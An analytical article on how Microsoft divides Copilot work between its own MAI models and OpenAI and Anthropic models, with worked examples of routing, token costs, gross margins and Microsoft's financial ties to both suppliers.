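The Excel claim is more ambitious because it compares a small model with the much more capable GPT-5.6. Microsoft AI did not list the "most common tasks" on which the two models received comparable user feedback, and it gave no scores, user count or margin of error. It also did not explain how it selected the prompts or whether both models received the same kinds of them.

Microsoft AI did not specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used for comparison. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists three, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 only two weeks before the post, so unless Microsoft had early access, it had little time to collect feedback on that model in Excel.

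Users giving feedback can also miss mistakes. If a formula leaves out the last row of a table, the total may look plausible, and the user may be satisfied with a wrong answer. In a stronger test, specialists would check the finished workbooks without knowing which model produced them.

Leaving out hard tasks could hide a large difference between the models. Suppose nine in ten requests are common ones and both models get 95% of them right. On the remaining hard requests, the frontier model succeeds 80% of the time and the small one 40%. A comparison of common tasks would show no difference, and across all requests the gap would be only four percentage points. Yet the small model would fail three times as often on the hard requests, which may include the financial models and forecasts that matter most to a business.

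Microsoft AI found a weakness of this kind in MAI-Code-1-Flash, the coding model from which it made the Excel one. It wrote 186 trick questions, some of which looked like well-known puzzles but had a changed detail that made the usual answer wrong. The model scored 85.8% overall, after an adjustment that Microsoft AI did not explain, but less than 50% on questions where a familiar method leads to the wrong answer. A model could make the same mistake with a spreadsheet, for instance if a column labelled "total" already includes tax.

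Microsoft can make up for a smaller model's weaknesses by sending difficult requests to a larger one, as it does in its security product MDASH. Suleyman wrote that a small MAI model handles up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 takes the exceptionally hard ones. Together, the two models beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, at half the cost. Because the result comes from both models, it doesn't show how well the MAI model would do without OpenAI's.

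## Which Copilot work runs on whose models now?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still appear to handle most language tasks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. MAI models answer some common requests in Excel, make images in PowerPoint and write code for millions of GitHub Copilot users. Microsoft was still testing them in Outlook in July 2026. Microsoft can quickly change which models do what, because its own software now picks the model for nine in ten Copilot requests.

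### How Microsoft makes models replaceable

The harness, the software around a model, supplies its instructions, tools and relevant data, including earlier messages, and carries out the actions it chooses.

On the July earnings call, Nadella said Microsoft was keeping four things separate from any one family of models: the harness, the context (such as relevant emails and files), the memory of earlier work and the "action space" (the things an agent can do). These stay in place when Microsoft changes the model. Nadella told Stratechery in June that Microsoft uses GitHub Copilot's harness across the company, including for office work and security. The harness can run models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. MAI models have an advantage because Microsoft trains them in this harness.

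Changing the model still takes work. Thompson, the interviewer, said he had heard that swapping models in GitHub Copilot was not quite as easy as it looked. Models differ in how they use tools and follow instructions, so a harness that suits one may get worse results from another. Microsoft and OpenAI optimised GPT-5.6 together for office tasks, according to Quartz (2026), which suggests that even a very capable model needs some adapting to its use.

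In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Microsoft marketing executive Spataro (2026) writes that Microsoft 365 Copilot's Auto setting selects the model and the amount of effort for each task, balancing quality, speed and cost. Employees can instead pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic if their employer allows it. Spataro does not mention MAI models as a manual choice, so office workers probably get them mainly through Auto.

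Few Copilot users seem to choose a model themselves. Nadella said on the October call that 90% of Copilot queries used Auto (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft can therefore move a whole category of requests to an MAI model without any action from customers.

Nadella told Stratechery that training models to do this routing was one of the biggest pieces of work at Microsoft. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) describes a separate Microsoft model, Decision-1.1, for quick choices such as classifying or routing a request. It attaches a confidence score to each choice so that an application can hold back when confidence is low. Dotson does not say whether Auto uses Decision-1.1.

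### An easy and a hard request in Excel

This example is illustrative and does not describe Microsoft's actual rules. An employee has a workbook of 400 orders and asks Copilot to add a column showing each price with 20% tax. The harness collects the column headings and a few sample rows. The router classifies this as a common task and chooses a small MAI model at low effort. The model returns an instruction to put the formula =D2*1.2 in the first empty column and copy it down. The harness makes the edit and sends back the results, which the model checks for errors. The job takes two or three calls to the model.

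The employee then asks for a three-year cash forecast under three scenarios that accounts for recent emails about late-paying customers. This time the router chooses a frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic and allows it more effort. The model reads several sheets, searches the emails, writes down its assumptions, builds the forecast and tests it, which may take dozens of calls. The harness saves the plan and the result of each step. If the model becomes unavailable halfway through, the harness can give that record to another model to continue the work.

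The router should use the small model when its extra errors cost less than the frontier model's higher price. If the frontier model costs 7 cents more per request and a wrong answer costs the employee $2 in lost time, the small model is the better choice if it fails on fewer than 3.5 extra requests per hundred (7 cents ÷ $2). It might fail on one extra request per hundred for the tax column, but on 40 for the forecast.

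But Microsoft pays the 7 cents and the customer loses the $2, so when Copilot has a fixed monthly price, Microsoft has a reason to use the small model more often than customers would want. Customers can respond by choosing a model themselves or cancelling, but only if they notice the mistakes.

### The division by product

In the table, "confirmed" means Microsoft has announced the use, "reported" means the information comes from journalists, and "planned" means Microsoft has described the use only as future or unfinished work.

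| Product | MAI models | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | Confirmed for some common tasks | GPT-5.6 preferred from July; Claude reported as the default from May |
| Outlook | Confirmed as a pilot; live prompts reported | Reported to have done more of the work before July |
| PowerPoint | Confirmed for images; a model for other work planned | GPT-5.6 preferred from July; Claude reported as the default from May |
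| Teams | Reported for transcription | Not on OpenAI's July list of products |
| Copilot Chat | Planned | GPT-5.6 preferred from July; users can choose either company's models |
| Cowork | Promised by Nadella, without a date | Claude at launch; GPT-5.6 preferred from July |
| GitHub Copilot | Confirmed since June | Users can choose either company's models |

The evidence is strongest for GitHub Copilot and Excel, where Microsoft has named the model and compared it with others. Excel may have started using MAI models earlier than the July reports suggest. The Stack wrote in June that some Excel Copilot prompts already used a specially tuned one.

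In PowerPoint, images and text need separate models, so an MAI model can draw a picture for a slide while GPT or Claude writes the words. Suleyman wrote in July that an MAI image model was also the default for important editing tasks in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. In Teams, an MAI model transcribes speech, according to The Stack, but a different model could then summarise the meeting or answer questions about it. Microsoft can replace these specialised models without having a language model as good as its suppliers' best.

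In July, Microsoft AI listed the next products to get specially trained models. The list did not include Word, but it ended with "and more".

### GPT-5.6 as the preferred model

On 9 July, two days after Bloomberg's report, OpenAI announced a much more visible change in the other direction. The change, described in *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), covers Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork. In the announcement, Nitin Agrawal, a Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, said Microsoft was excited to continue building with OpenAI.

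OpenAI was also regaining ground from Anthropic. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026) reports that Claude had become the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May and was due to become the default in Word later in the year. Microsoft had not said whether it would reverse those defaults or how a "preferred" model would work alongside the menu in Copilot Chat.

Microsoft confirmed two weeks later that an MAI model was live in Excel, so "preferred" cannot mean exclusive. GPT-5.6 most likely became the usual choice for work that Microsoft had no particular reason to send elsewhere. An MAI model could have taken some of the routine requests while GPT-5.6 handled most of the rest.

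Microsoft also began sending some prompts to OpenAI models running on OpenAI's own computers. It had previously relied on copies it ran itself through Azure. *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), Microsoft's notice to customers' IT administrators, explains that models operated by OpenAI would give customers quicker access to new releases. The setting that allows this was off at first, but Microsoft planned to turn it on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator objected.

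This made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI in one respect, because Copilot loses these models if OpenAI's service fails. Microsoft planned to offer GPT-5.6 through Azure as well, so it had a fallback, though availability could differ between Copilot features. It warned administrators that some features might stop working if they blocked the models OpenAI operates, so Microsoft could not yet replace every model without customers noticing.

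Between 24 July and 11 November, Microsoft added six more models from the two suppliers to its workplace Copilot:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 11 November.
- **OpenAI:** GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and GPT-6 Sol on 22 September.

On 5 November Microsoft also announced that it was bringing Claude into its EU Data Boundary, which keeps European customers' data in Europe. This should make Claude easier to adopt for companies that had kept it switched off because of where it processed their data. Microsoft was therefore expanding its use of Anthropic five months after Suleyman had said he wanted to eliminate the cost.

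### Can Cowork run without Claude?

Cowork, the agent for longer office tasks, is a hard test of whether Microsoft can replace a supplier. At launch it used both Claude and the harness from Anthropic's Claude Cowork product, according to IDM. Thompson told Nadella in June that he thought the important connection in AI products was increasingly between the model and its harness, and that Cowork might need both from the same company.

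Nadella disagreed. He said the version he was using already defaulted mostly to GPT and ran on the same harness as GitHub Copilot. He promised that every Microsoft product would have models from Anthropic, OpenAI and MAI, and that customers could add their own. Thompson accepted this during the interview but later found that Microsoft's documentation still named only Anthropic's models.

The most likely explanation is that Nadella was using a newer version than customers had. Cowork became generally available on 16 June, and on 9 July OpenAI listed it among the products where GPT-5.6 was the preferred model. By November, Microsoft had combined Chat and Cowork in one starting screen called Home. Spataro writes that Auto chooses the models there and may suggest moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork.

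Thompson's doubt was reasonable in June, but Microsoft's public material now supports Nadella's main point that Cowork can use OpenAI's models. That does not prove Cowork would work equally well without Claude. An administrator could test this by blocking Anthropic's models and repeating long tasks, such as preparing a budget from several workbooks and a month of emails. If Cowork completed as many correctly with GPT, GPT would be a real substitute for Claude. Microsoft would still depend on an outside supplier, because there is no evidence so far of an MAI model doing Cowork's hardest tasks.

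### How much of the work do MAI models do?

If each of Microsoft 365 Copilot's 30 million paid seats generated one prompt a week, and MAI models handled 50,000 of those prompts, a number within the range Bloomberg reported for Excel and Outlook, MAI models would be handling 0.17% of the total.

The true share of all Copilot prompts was probably smaller, because many employees send more than one prompt a week. At ten prompts per seat a week, it would be less than 0.02%, or one in 6,000. The share within Excel and Outlook could be much larger. If each seat sent one prompt a week and only one Copilot prompt in 20 came from those two applications, the same 50,000 would be 3.3% of the prompts sent in them.

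These estimates describe early July. Microsoft had confirmed the Excel model by the end of that month and may have sent it far more work since. The October earnings call gave newer figures, but Nadella did not say which models handled the 90% of queries that used Auto. Auto can send a query to GPT, Claude or an MAI model, so the 90% figure does not measure MAI's share.

On Microsoft's earnings call, Nadella said that 3 million people had used MAI Code Flash in GitHub Copilot in the previous month, according to 东方财富网's Chinese transcript, *微软财报会实录* (2026). That equals 6% of the 50 million GitHub Copilot users Microsoft reported in July, but the 50 million may include people who had stopped using the product. The user count also doesn't show how much of their work the model did, since someone who tried it once counts the same as someone who used it all day.

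Nadella also said that an MAI security model supported more than 40% of scans in Microsoft's code scanner. This figure directly measures how much work had moved, and it is hundreds of times the illustrative share for office prompts. Scanning code is a narrower job than answering any question an employee might ask, so a small model is easier to train for it.

### The November releases

At Ignite, its November conference for business customers, Microsoft announced seven more MAI models. The most important for the division of Copilot work was MAI Code 2, a model for demanding programming tasks. It became generally available on GitHub together with MAI Code 2 Flash, a smaller version for everyday coding.

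Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts MAI Code 2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% of that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a lower price than either. It compares the Flash version with two small models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Microsoft had compared its first coding model only with small models, so it was now trying to take over harder work too.

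If Opus solved 80 of 100 tasks, a model with 96% of its score would solve about 77 and fail on 23 instead of 20. A programmer might accept the extra failures for routine changes but not for a difficult repair. Microsoft AI also compared its model with Opus 5.5 rather than Fable 5.2, which had reached Copilot six days earlier.

Nadella said in October that Microsoft had finished the first stage of training for MAI Base 2, a general model from which it would make its next reasoning, coding and security models. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* summarises the goal as approaching the capabilities of leading models within three to six months of their release. This is more modest than Suleyman's aim in April to reach the state of the art by 2027. Even if Microsoft meets the three-to-six-month goal, it will need OpenAI or Anthropic for the newest capabilities during those months.

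GitHub Copilot can also combine several models on one task through Copilot Fusion, a feature that became generally available in October. Nadella had told Stratechery that he liked using one model to check the work of others. If a cheap model does most of a task and a frontier model handles only the difficult parts, Microsoft can buy less from its suppliers without removing them from the product.

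### Models from other companies

Microsoft is also adding suppliers, though mostly for customers who build their own AI systems. The Mistral models that Nadella announced in July are for Microsoft's Sovereign Cloud, not the standard Copilot menu. In June, Microsoft was reportedly considering hosting DeepSeek for Azure customers, but that would not necessarily mean using the model in Excel or Outlook.

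Nadella said that customers would be able to take an open-weight model, train it further and use it in Copilot. Aragon Research's *Microsoft Deploys MAI Models To Cut Copilot Costs* argues that software companies can no longer afford to send every simple prompt to a very large model. A small open-weight model could handle such prompts, as an MAI model does.

Microsoft built Decision-1.1, its model for quick choices, on Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Because Microsoft can run Gemma 4 on its own computers, it gets some of the independence of an in-house model without paying for all the training. It still relies on Google or another developer to release a better open-weight model.

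## How much can Microsoft save by using its own models?

Microsoft has not published how much its MAI models save in total. At published prices, a small MAI model costs almost 90% less per request than Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range Anthropic model. But the MAI models handling Excel and Outlook prompts in early July 2026 probably saved no more than a few thousand dollars a week. The savings become significant only if Microsoft moves billions of requests to its own models, and they also have to cover the cost of building those models.

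### Why AI strains software margins

Ordinary software is expensive to write but cheap to deliver. An employee who opens Excel fifty times a day costs Microsoft hardly more than one who opens it once a month, and Microsoft charges the same subscription for both. This is why software companies usually have high gross margins.

Every request to an AI assistant adds to the cost of inference, so if Microsoft sells a seat at a fixed monthly price, the heaviest users are its least profitable customers.

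For one seat in one month:

gross margin = price − (tokens used × cost per token) − other delivery costs

The other costs include storage, networking and customer support. Dividing the result by the price gives the margin as a percentage. If Microsoft moves some of the tokens to a cheaper model, it saves:

saving = share moved × tokens used × (old cost per token − new cost per token)

This assumes both models use the same number of tokens per task. If the cheaper model needs twice as many, Microsoft saves less.

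### A worked example

The Indiana Office of Technology, the state government's IT department, publishes a guide to GitHub Copilot's prices. In the guide, a typical chat request uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and costs about 1.4 cents with Claude Sonnet 5. At the guide's prices for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, Microsoft's small coding model, the same request costs 0.16 cents.

Suppose Microsoft sells an assistant for $19 a month with no limit on use, and its other delivery costs are $2. The table shows what Microsoft would earn from one employee if Claude answered every request, and if an MAI model handled 60% of them.

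| Requests a month | Gross margin with Claude only | Gross margin with 60% moved to MAI |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $10.00 (53%) | $13.72 (72%) |
| 1,000 | $3.00 (16%) | $10.44 (55%) |
| 2,000 | −$11.00 (−58%) | $3.88 (20%) |

If Microsoft used only Claude, it would start to lose money at about 1,200 requests a month, or nearly 60 per working day. If it moved 60% of the work to its own models, it could serve about 2,600 requests a month before losing money. Employees could therefore double their use without reducing Microsoft's margin.

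These are the prices customers pay, and Microsoft's own costs may be quite different. Microsoft may get a discount on Claude, which would make the saving smaller. The price of the MAI model may include some profit for Microsoft, in which case the model costs less to run than the price used in the example.

Mistakes by the cheaper model would reduce the saving. If one in ten moved requests fails and the employee repeats it with Claude, the saving per moved request falls from 1.24 cents to 1.10 cents. Microsoft would still save money until almost nine in ten needed repeating, but customers would stop using the model long before failures reached that rate.

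When an agent sends the same history again at each step of a long task, the computer can reuse work it has already done on that text, which is called caching. The Indiana guide lists cached input for the MAI model at $0.02 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price, so rereading a history of 100,000 tokens costs 0.2 cents instead of 2 cents. But one model cannot use another's cache. If Copilot switches models halfway through, the new one has to process the whole history at full price, so Microsoft saves more by choosing the right model at the start.

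### How much of the saving comes from size?

Other companies' models can also be cheap. The Indiana guide puts the same chat request at about 0.07 cents with GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, which is less than half the price of the MAI model. MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's larger reasoning model, costs more. IntuitionLabs' *microsoft mai models explained* lists it from $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices the request costs 1.2 cents, only 14% less than with Claude Sonnet 5.

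Most of the saving in the example therefore comes from using a small model. Building it in-house also lets Microsoft specialise the model for one product and avoid paying an outside developer's profit margin on each request. Microsoft's licence lets it adapt OpenAI's models too, so the most important comparison for Excel is between a specially trained MAI model and a specially trained small OpenAI model, which Microsoft has not published.

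In July, at 50,000 Excel and Outlook prompts a week, which is in line with Bloomberg's report, the example's saving of 1.24 cents per prompt would come to $620 a week. If each prompt needed ten calls to the model, the weekly saving would be $6,200. With savings this small, the early switch makes more sense as a test of the models than as a way to cut costs.

### Replacing Claude and replacing OpenAI's models

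When Microsoft uses an MAI model instead of Claude to handle a request, it doesn't have to pay Anthropic, but it has to run the model on its own chips, which takes up some of its computing capacity.

Microsoft can free up chips by replacing an OpenAI model that it already runs under its licence with a smaller MAI model. If Excel's common tasks occupied 100 chips with the OpenAI model and needed only 20 with the MAI model, Microsoft would have 80 chips to use for something else. It may save little or nothing in payments to OpenAI, because its revenue-share payments ended in April.

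Some Copilot requests go to OpenAI models running on OpenAI's computers, an option Microsoft introduced in July. Replacing these models would presumably work more like replacing Claude, but the companies have not announced what Microsoft pays for them.

The first kind of saving can't exceed the Anthropic bill, which was nearly $500 million a year in the January 2026 estimate. Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June was $214 billion. If Microsoft eliminated the whole bill and ran the replacements at no cost, its cloud gross margin would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

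### Why has Microsoft's cloud margin fallen?

Microsoft Cloud combines Azure with online subscriptions such as Microsoft 365. Its gross margin fell from 71% in the September 2024 quarter to 68% in the September 2025 quarter, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. By the June 2026 quarter it was 65%. According to AlphaSense's summary of the October earnings call, the margin rose to 66% in the September 2026 quarter, and Microsoft expected about 65% in the following quarter.

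Payments to AI suppliers can explain only part of this fall. Three percentage points of the June quarter's $59.3 billion in cloud revenue equals about $1.8 billion. Microsoft's Anthropic bill was about $125 million a quarter, based on the January estimate. It may have been much higher by June, but Anthropic's prospectus suggests it was at most around $800 million a quarter, less than half of the fall.

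On the July call, Microsoft attributed the lower margin to investment in AI infrastructure, greater use of its products and a shift of sales towards Azure. Efficiency gains offset some of the effect.

Microsoft's overall margin can fall as Azure's share of sales grows, even if no product becomes less profitable. Microsoft has to buy, house and power the computers it rents out through Azure, so it normally keeps less of each dollar of Azure sales than of each dollar of software subscriptions.

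Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, 48% more than a year before (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Microsoft's total cloud revenue rose 30% to $63.9 billion, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Azure's share of cloud revenue therefore rose from about 46% to 52% in a year.

Microsoft does not publish Azure's gross margin. For this shift to explain the whole two-point fall from 68% to 66%, Azure's margin would have to be about 32 percentage points below that of the other cloud products, for example 51% against 83%. That gap is large but possible. The actual gap could be larger, because Microsoft said improvements in Azure's own margin had offset part of the shift's effect.

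Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that growing use of Microsoft 365 Copilot had slightly lowered the gross margin of the division that includes Office. GitHub Copilot had a similar effect on the cloud division. MAI models could help with these declines. They would do little about the decline caused by the shift towards Azure, a lower-margin product whose growth still increases Microsoft's total profit.

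### What Microsoft says its models have saved

Microsoft's efficiency figures are impressive, but they cover different amounts of its business. Most are about GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that run most AI models.

| Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|
| An MAI model can run on older A100 and H100 chips | Common tasks in Excel |
| 89% lower GPU costs | An MAI voice model in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software |
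| Up to 84% lower GPU costs | An MAI image model in PowerPoint |
| 40% better performance per watt | MAI models running on Maia 200, Microsoft's own AI chip |
| 30% better performance per dollar | Maia 200 compared with the newest hardware in Microsoft's data centres |
| Four times the throughput since the start of the year | Copilot's workloads, with no particular model named |

None of these figures applies to the whole company. The two largest savings are each for a single feature, and Microsoft did not say which models it replaced or how much those features cost before. If images in PowerPoint accounted for 1% of Copilot's GPU costs, an 84% saving on them would cut the total by 0.84%. "Up to" also means that some uses saved less.

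A small model has an advantage in Excel because it does not need the newest chips. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, and Microsoft already owns many of both. Microsoft AI wrote that being able to use older chips "significantly lowers the cost of deployment" but gave no amount. Microsoft gives up rental income when it uses older chips itself, but less than it would with new ones. Moving Excel's routine work to older chips leaves the newest ones for large models that need them.

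The Maia 200 figures cover many products. Power often limits how many chips a data centre can hold, so a 40% improvement in performance per watt would let Microsoft do 40% more work with the same electricity supply, or the same work with about 29% less power. Microsoft designs the MAI models and the chip together, which may explain the gain, but it did not specify the baseline. Maia 200 also runs OpenAI's models, so its better performance per dollar is not necessarily a reason to replace them.

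The same is true of the increase in Copilot's throughput, the amount of work the hardware completes in a given time. If Microsoft can process four times as many requests on the same chips, the cost of each falls by 75%. AlphaSense reports a further increase of more than 50% in the September quarter, which Microsoft credited to better use of its infrastructure. Such improvements can make any model Microsoft hosts cheaper to run. As OpenAI's models become cheaper to run, Microsoft can save fewer dollars by replacing them.

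Microsoft can also cut costs by using large models less often. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft said that Copilot Fusion, which combines several models on one coding task, saves up to 77%. Nadella told an analyst that the saving was 75% on a single coding benchmark. Neither figure measures what customers save on average in everyday work.

### What is a freed chip worth?

The value of a chip that Copilot no longer needs depends on whether Microsoft has another use for it. In 2026 it did, because customers wanted more Azure capacity than Microsoft could supply. Hood said in July that efficiency gains were "quickly monetized". AlphaSense's summary of the October call describes the same shortage and reports that revenue from Foundry had more than tripled in a year. Microsoft attributed the growth partly to more efficient use of its GPUs and a decision to give customers more of its capacity.

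Suppose a chip uses 12 cents of electricity an hour and Azure can rent it out for $3 an hour. If a customer is waiting, moving a Copilot task off that chip brings in $3 of new revenue an hour. If no customer is waiting, Microsoft can switch the chip off, but it saves only 12 cents an hour because it has already paid for the chip.

The capacity shortage matters most when Microsoft replaces OpenAI's models, because freed capacity is Microsoft's main gain from doing so. While the shortage lasts, an MAI model that does the same work on fewer chips can increase Azure's sales almost at once. If the shortage ended, Microsoft would benefit more slowly, by buying fewer new chips. Hood said in July that Microsoft could slow chip purchases if demand changed, because chips have shorter lead times than buildings.

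Even a small reduction in equipment purchases would be valuable. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, puts Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter at $45.2 billion. About three-quarters of that went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Spending 1% less on this equipment would save roughly $340 million in a quarter, more than twice the January estimate of Microsoft's Anthropic bill.

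But Microsoft's own models also take capacity away from customers, first for research and training and then for answering requests. Herrera writes that Microsoft has struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models. When analysts asked about capacity in October 2025, Nadella said Microsoft was willing to refuse business that was too concentrated. Millward quotes him as saying, "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability", which he said would set Microsoft apart in the long run. By this reasoning, Microsoft was giving up some Azure revenue in 2025 in the hope of a larger return later.

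### What do the MAI models cost to build?

Microsoft has not published the cost of its MAI programme. It records the work mostly as research and development, which it deducts after calculating gross margin. If Microsoft stopped paying Anthropic $500 million a year and spent that money on researchers instead, its gross margin would rise but its operating profit would stay the same. Gross margin alone therefore makes in-house models look more profitable than they are.

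Microsoft's operating expenses rose by nearly $2 billion, or 10%, in the June 2026 quarter, to roughly $20 billion. The company attributed the rise mainly to staff, data and computing capacity for research. The increase covered the whole company and included severance payments and a write-down at Xbox, so only some of it was spent on AI models.

It is possible to estimate one part of the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token, three times as many as inference. For the first training stage of MAI-Thinking-1, with 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that comes to:

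6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 chip can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision often used for training, but developers typically achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, and the computing would cost around $13 million at $3 per chip-hour. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives no training time to check this against, and Microsoft may have used other chips.

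The $13 million is a small sum for Microsoft, but a final training run is only part of the work. Researchers first train many smaller models to find out what works, and some large runs fail. After the first stage of training, Microsoft still has to do the kind of reinforcement learning and product testing that made a small model useful in Excel. It also has to pay a team of specialists and license or collect data. These costs could easily be many times the $13 million.

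These costs also recur. Microsoft replaced its first small coding model after ten weeks, and a model that is good enough this year may disappoint customers next year. Staying a few months behind the leading developers should reduce them, because Microsoft can learn from methods others have already tested. AlphaSense reports that Microsoft aims to approach the best models' abilities at "a fraction of the training cost".

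Whether the programme pays for itself depends on how many requests Microsoft moves to its own models. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year and each request moved from Claude Sonnet 5 saves 1.24 cents, as in the earlier example. Microsoft would have to move about 81 billion requests a year to break even. That is around 220 a month for each of its 30 million Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, or ten every working day. Microsoft might reach that level if most Copilot users use it every day, but the tens of thousands of weekly prompts reported in July were far below that. Selling MAI models to other companies and renting out the freed chips would lower the number of requests needed.

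### Charging customers for what they use

Microsoft is also trying to make revenue rise with use. GitHub (2026) announced that it would start charging for Copilot by the token on 1 June 2026. Until then, a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost a customer the same amount. GitHub said it had absorbed much of the growing cost of inference and that this was "no longer sustainable". Before the change, it also paused online sign-ups for Copilot Business to keep the service reliable.

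GitHub kept its monthly prices but limited how much usage they cover. A Copilot Business seat still costs $19 a month and now includes $19 worth of credits. Each request uses credits according to the model's price and the number of tokens. A company can pool its employees' credits, and when they run out, the company can pay for more or stop. Suggestions that complete a line of code as the programmer types still cost nothing extra. GitHub also stopped letting people who had used up their allowance continue with a cheaper model.

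In the worked example, an employee who sent 2,000 requests to Claude cost Microsoft $11 more than the seat brought in. Under the new system, those requests would use $28 of credits. If the employee's company had no spare credits in its pool, it would pay $9 on top of the $19 seat price, and Microsoft's loss would shrink to $2. If Microsoft got Claude at 20% below the list price, it would make a profit of $3.60 and would no longer need an MAI model to avoid losing money on heavy users.

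Hood said the change improved GitHub Copilot's margins in the June quarter. Nadella said its revenue grew by more than 60% from the previous quarter while business seats continued to rise. Millward reports that the use of credits for GitHub's agents more than doubled in the September quarter.

Microsoft is extending usage-based billing to office work. In July it added this billing to Cowork and kept the monthly fee for a Copilot seat. The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the September quarter. Microsoft planned to turn the billing on by default for small and medium-sized businesses from 1 December, with a monthly limit of 4,000 credits per employee that customers can change or set to zero. Hood expected office customers to adopt it more slowly than programmers had. Most office workers have never had to consider what a question costs, and their employers are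 used to predictable bills.

Usage-based billing also changes who benefits from a cheaper model. When a seat has a fixed price and no usage limit, Microsoft keeps everything it saves by moving a request from Claude to an MAI model. The same is true under usage-based billing while a customer has credits that would otherwise go unused. Once the customer pays for extra use, the cheaper model reduces the customer's bill and therefore Microsoft's revenue.

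Microsoft could earn less by switching. With the same 20% discount on Claude, it would make 0.28 cents on a typical chat request, while the full price of that request with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is 0.16 cents. To earn more, Microsoft would need the lower price to attract much more use, or the switch to free capacity it could sell elsewhere. It therefore has the strongest incentive to replace Claude in fixed-price products, which still include much of the everyday work in Excel and Outlook.

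## What does Microsoft earn when OpenAI and Anthropic do well?

Microsoft earns most from the two companies by renting them computers. It received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, through Azure purchases and the capped revenue share. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $47.2 billion on Azure by June 2033. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI and a much smaller part of Anthropic. It therefore loses a little when Copilot stops using Claude, but saves considerably more.

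| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27% | Total not published; probably around 1% |
| Money invested | $11.9 billion paid by June 2026, of $13 billion promised | Up to $5 billion promised in November 2025; $1 billion paid in the November 2026 share sale |
| Azure commitment | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | At least $47.2 billion, from November 2026 to June 2033 |
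| Revenue for Microsoft | $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026; $10 billion in the following quarter | Not published |

### The stake in OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025 left Microsoft with a 27% stake, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still put the stake at 27%, the Polish site CentrumXP reports.

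By May 2026, OpenAI's valuation had passed $850 billion, according to Quartz. At that price, Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth about $230 billion, or 19 times what Microsoft had paid in by June. The usual estimate of $135 billion is out of date because it is based on a valuation of $500 billion.

Little of this gain appears in Microsoft's profits, because Microsoft uses the equity method. Under this method, an investor records its share of the other company's profits and losses but ignores changes in the market value of its stake. In the September 2025 quarter, OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. In the next quarter it added $7.6 billion, according to Microsoft, probably because of the restructuring. In the September 2026 quarter it added only $207 million. OpenAI did not necessarily make a profit that quarter, since an investor can also record a gain when the other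 company sells new shares at a high price. Microsoft excludes all these amounts from the adjusted profit it presents to investors.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

The $10 billion figure for the September quarter comes from Microsoft's quarterly filing. It was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue that quarter and, as Bishop points out, more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices. In the year to June, OpenAI had accounted for about 7% of revenue, an average of $6 billion a quarter.

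In recorded testimony at the Musk trial in May, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total through its relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft's annual filing shows two and a half times that amount for a single year. The figures may differ because Wetter recorded his testimony well before the trial or counted only some kinds of revenue.

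Microsoft does not publish its profit on OpenAI's business (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI But Keeps Profit Margins Hidden From Investors*). That profit depends heavily on how much of the $10 billion comes from computing and how much from the revenue share, which costs Microsoft almost nothing to earn.

At the September quarter's pace, OpenAI would take a little over six years to spend $250 billion. Part of what it pays is revenue share rather than purchases, so it would take longer unless its purchases keep growing. The companies have not published a timetable.

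### What the November share offering did for Microsoft

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to TechInformed. Microsoft has not said how much of that it had paid by the time Anthropic went public a year later.

Microsoft bought more shares in that offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that Microsoft and six other companies had together bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the public offering price of $83 a share. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Microsoft bought 12,048,192 shares for $1 billion. That is 0.09% of the company. It is unclear whether the $1 billion counts towards the $5 billion Microsoft promised earlier.

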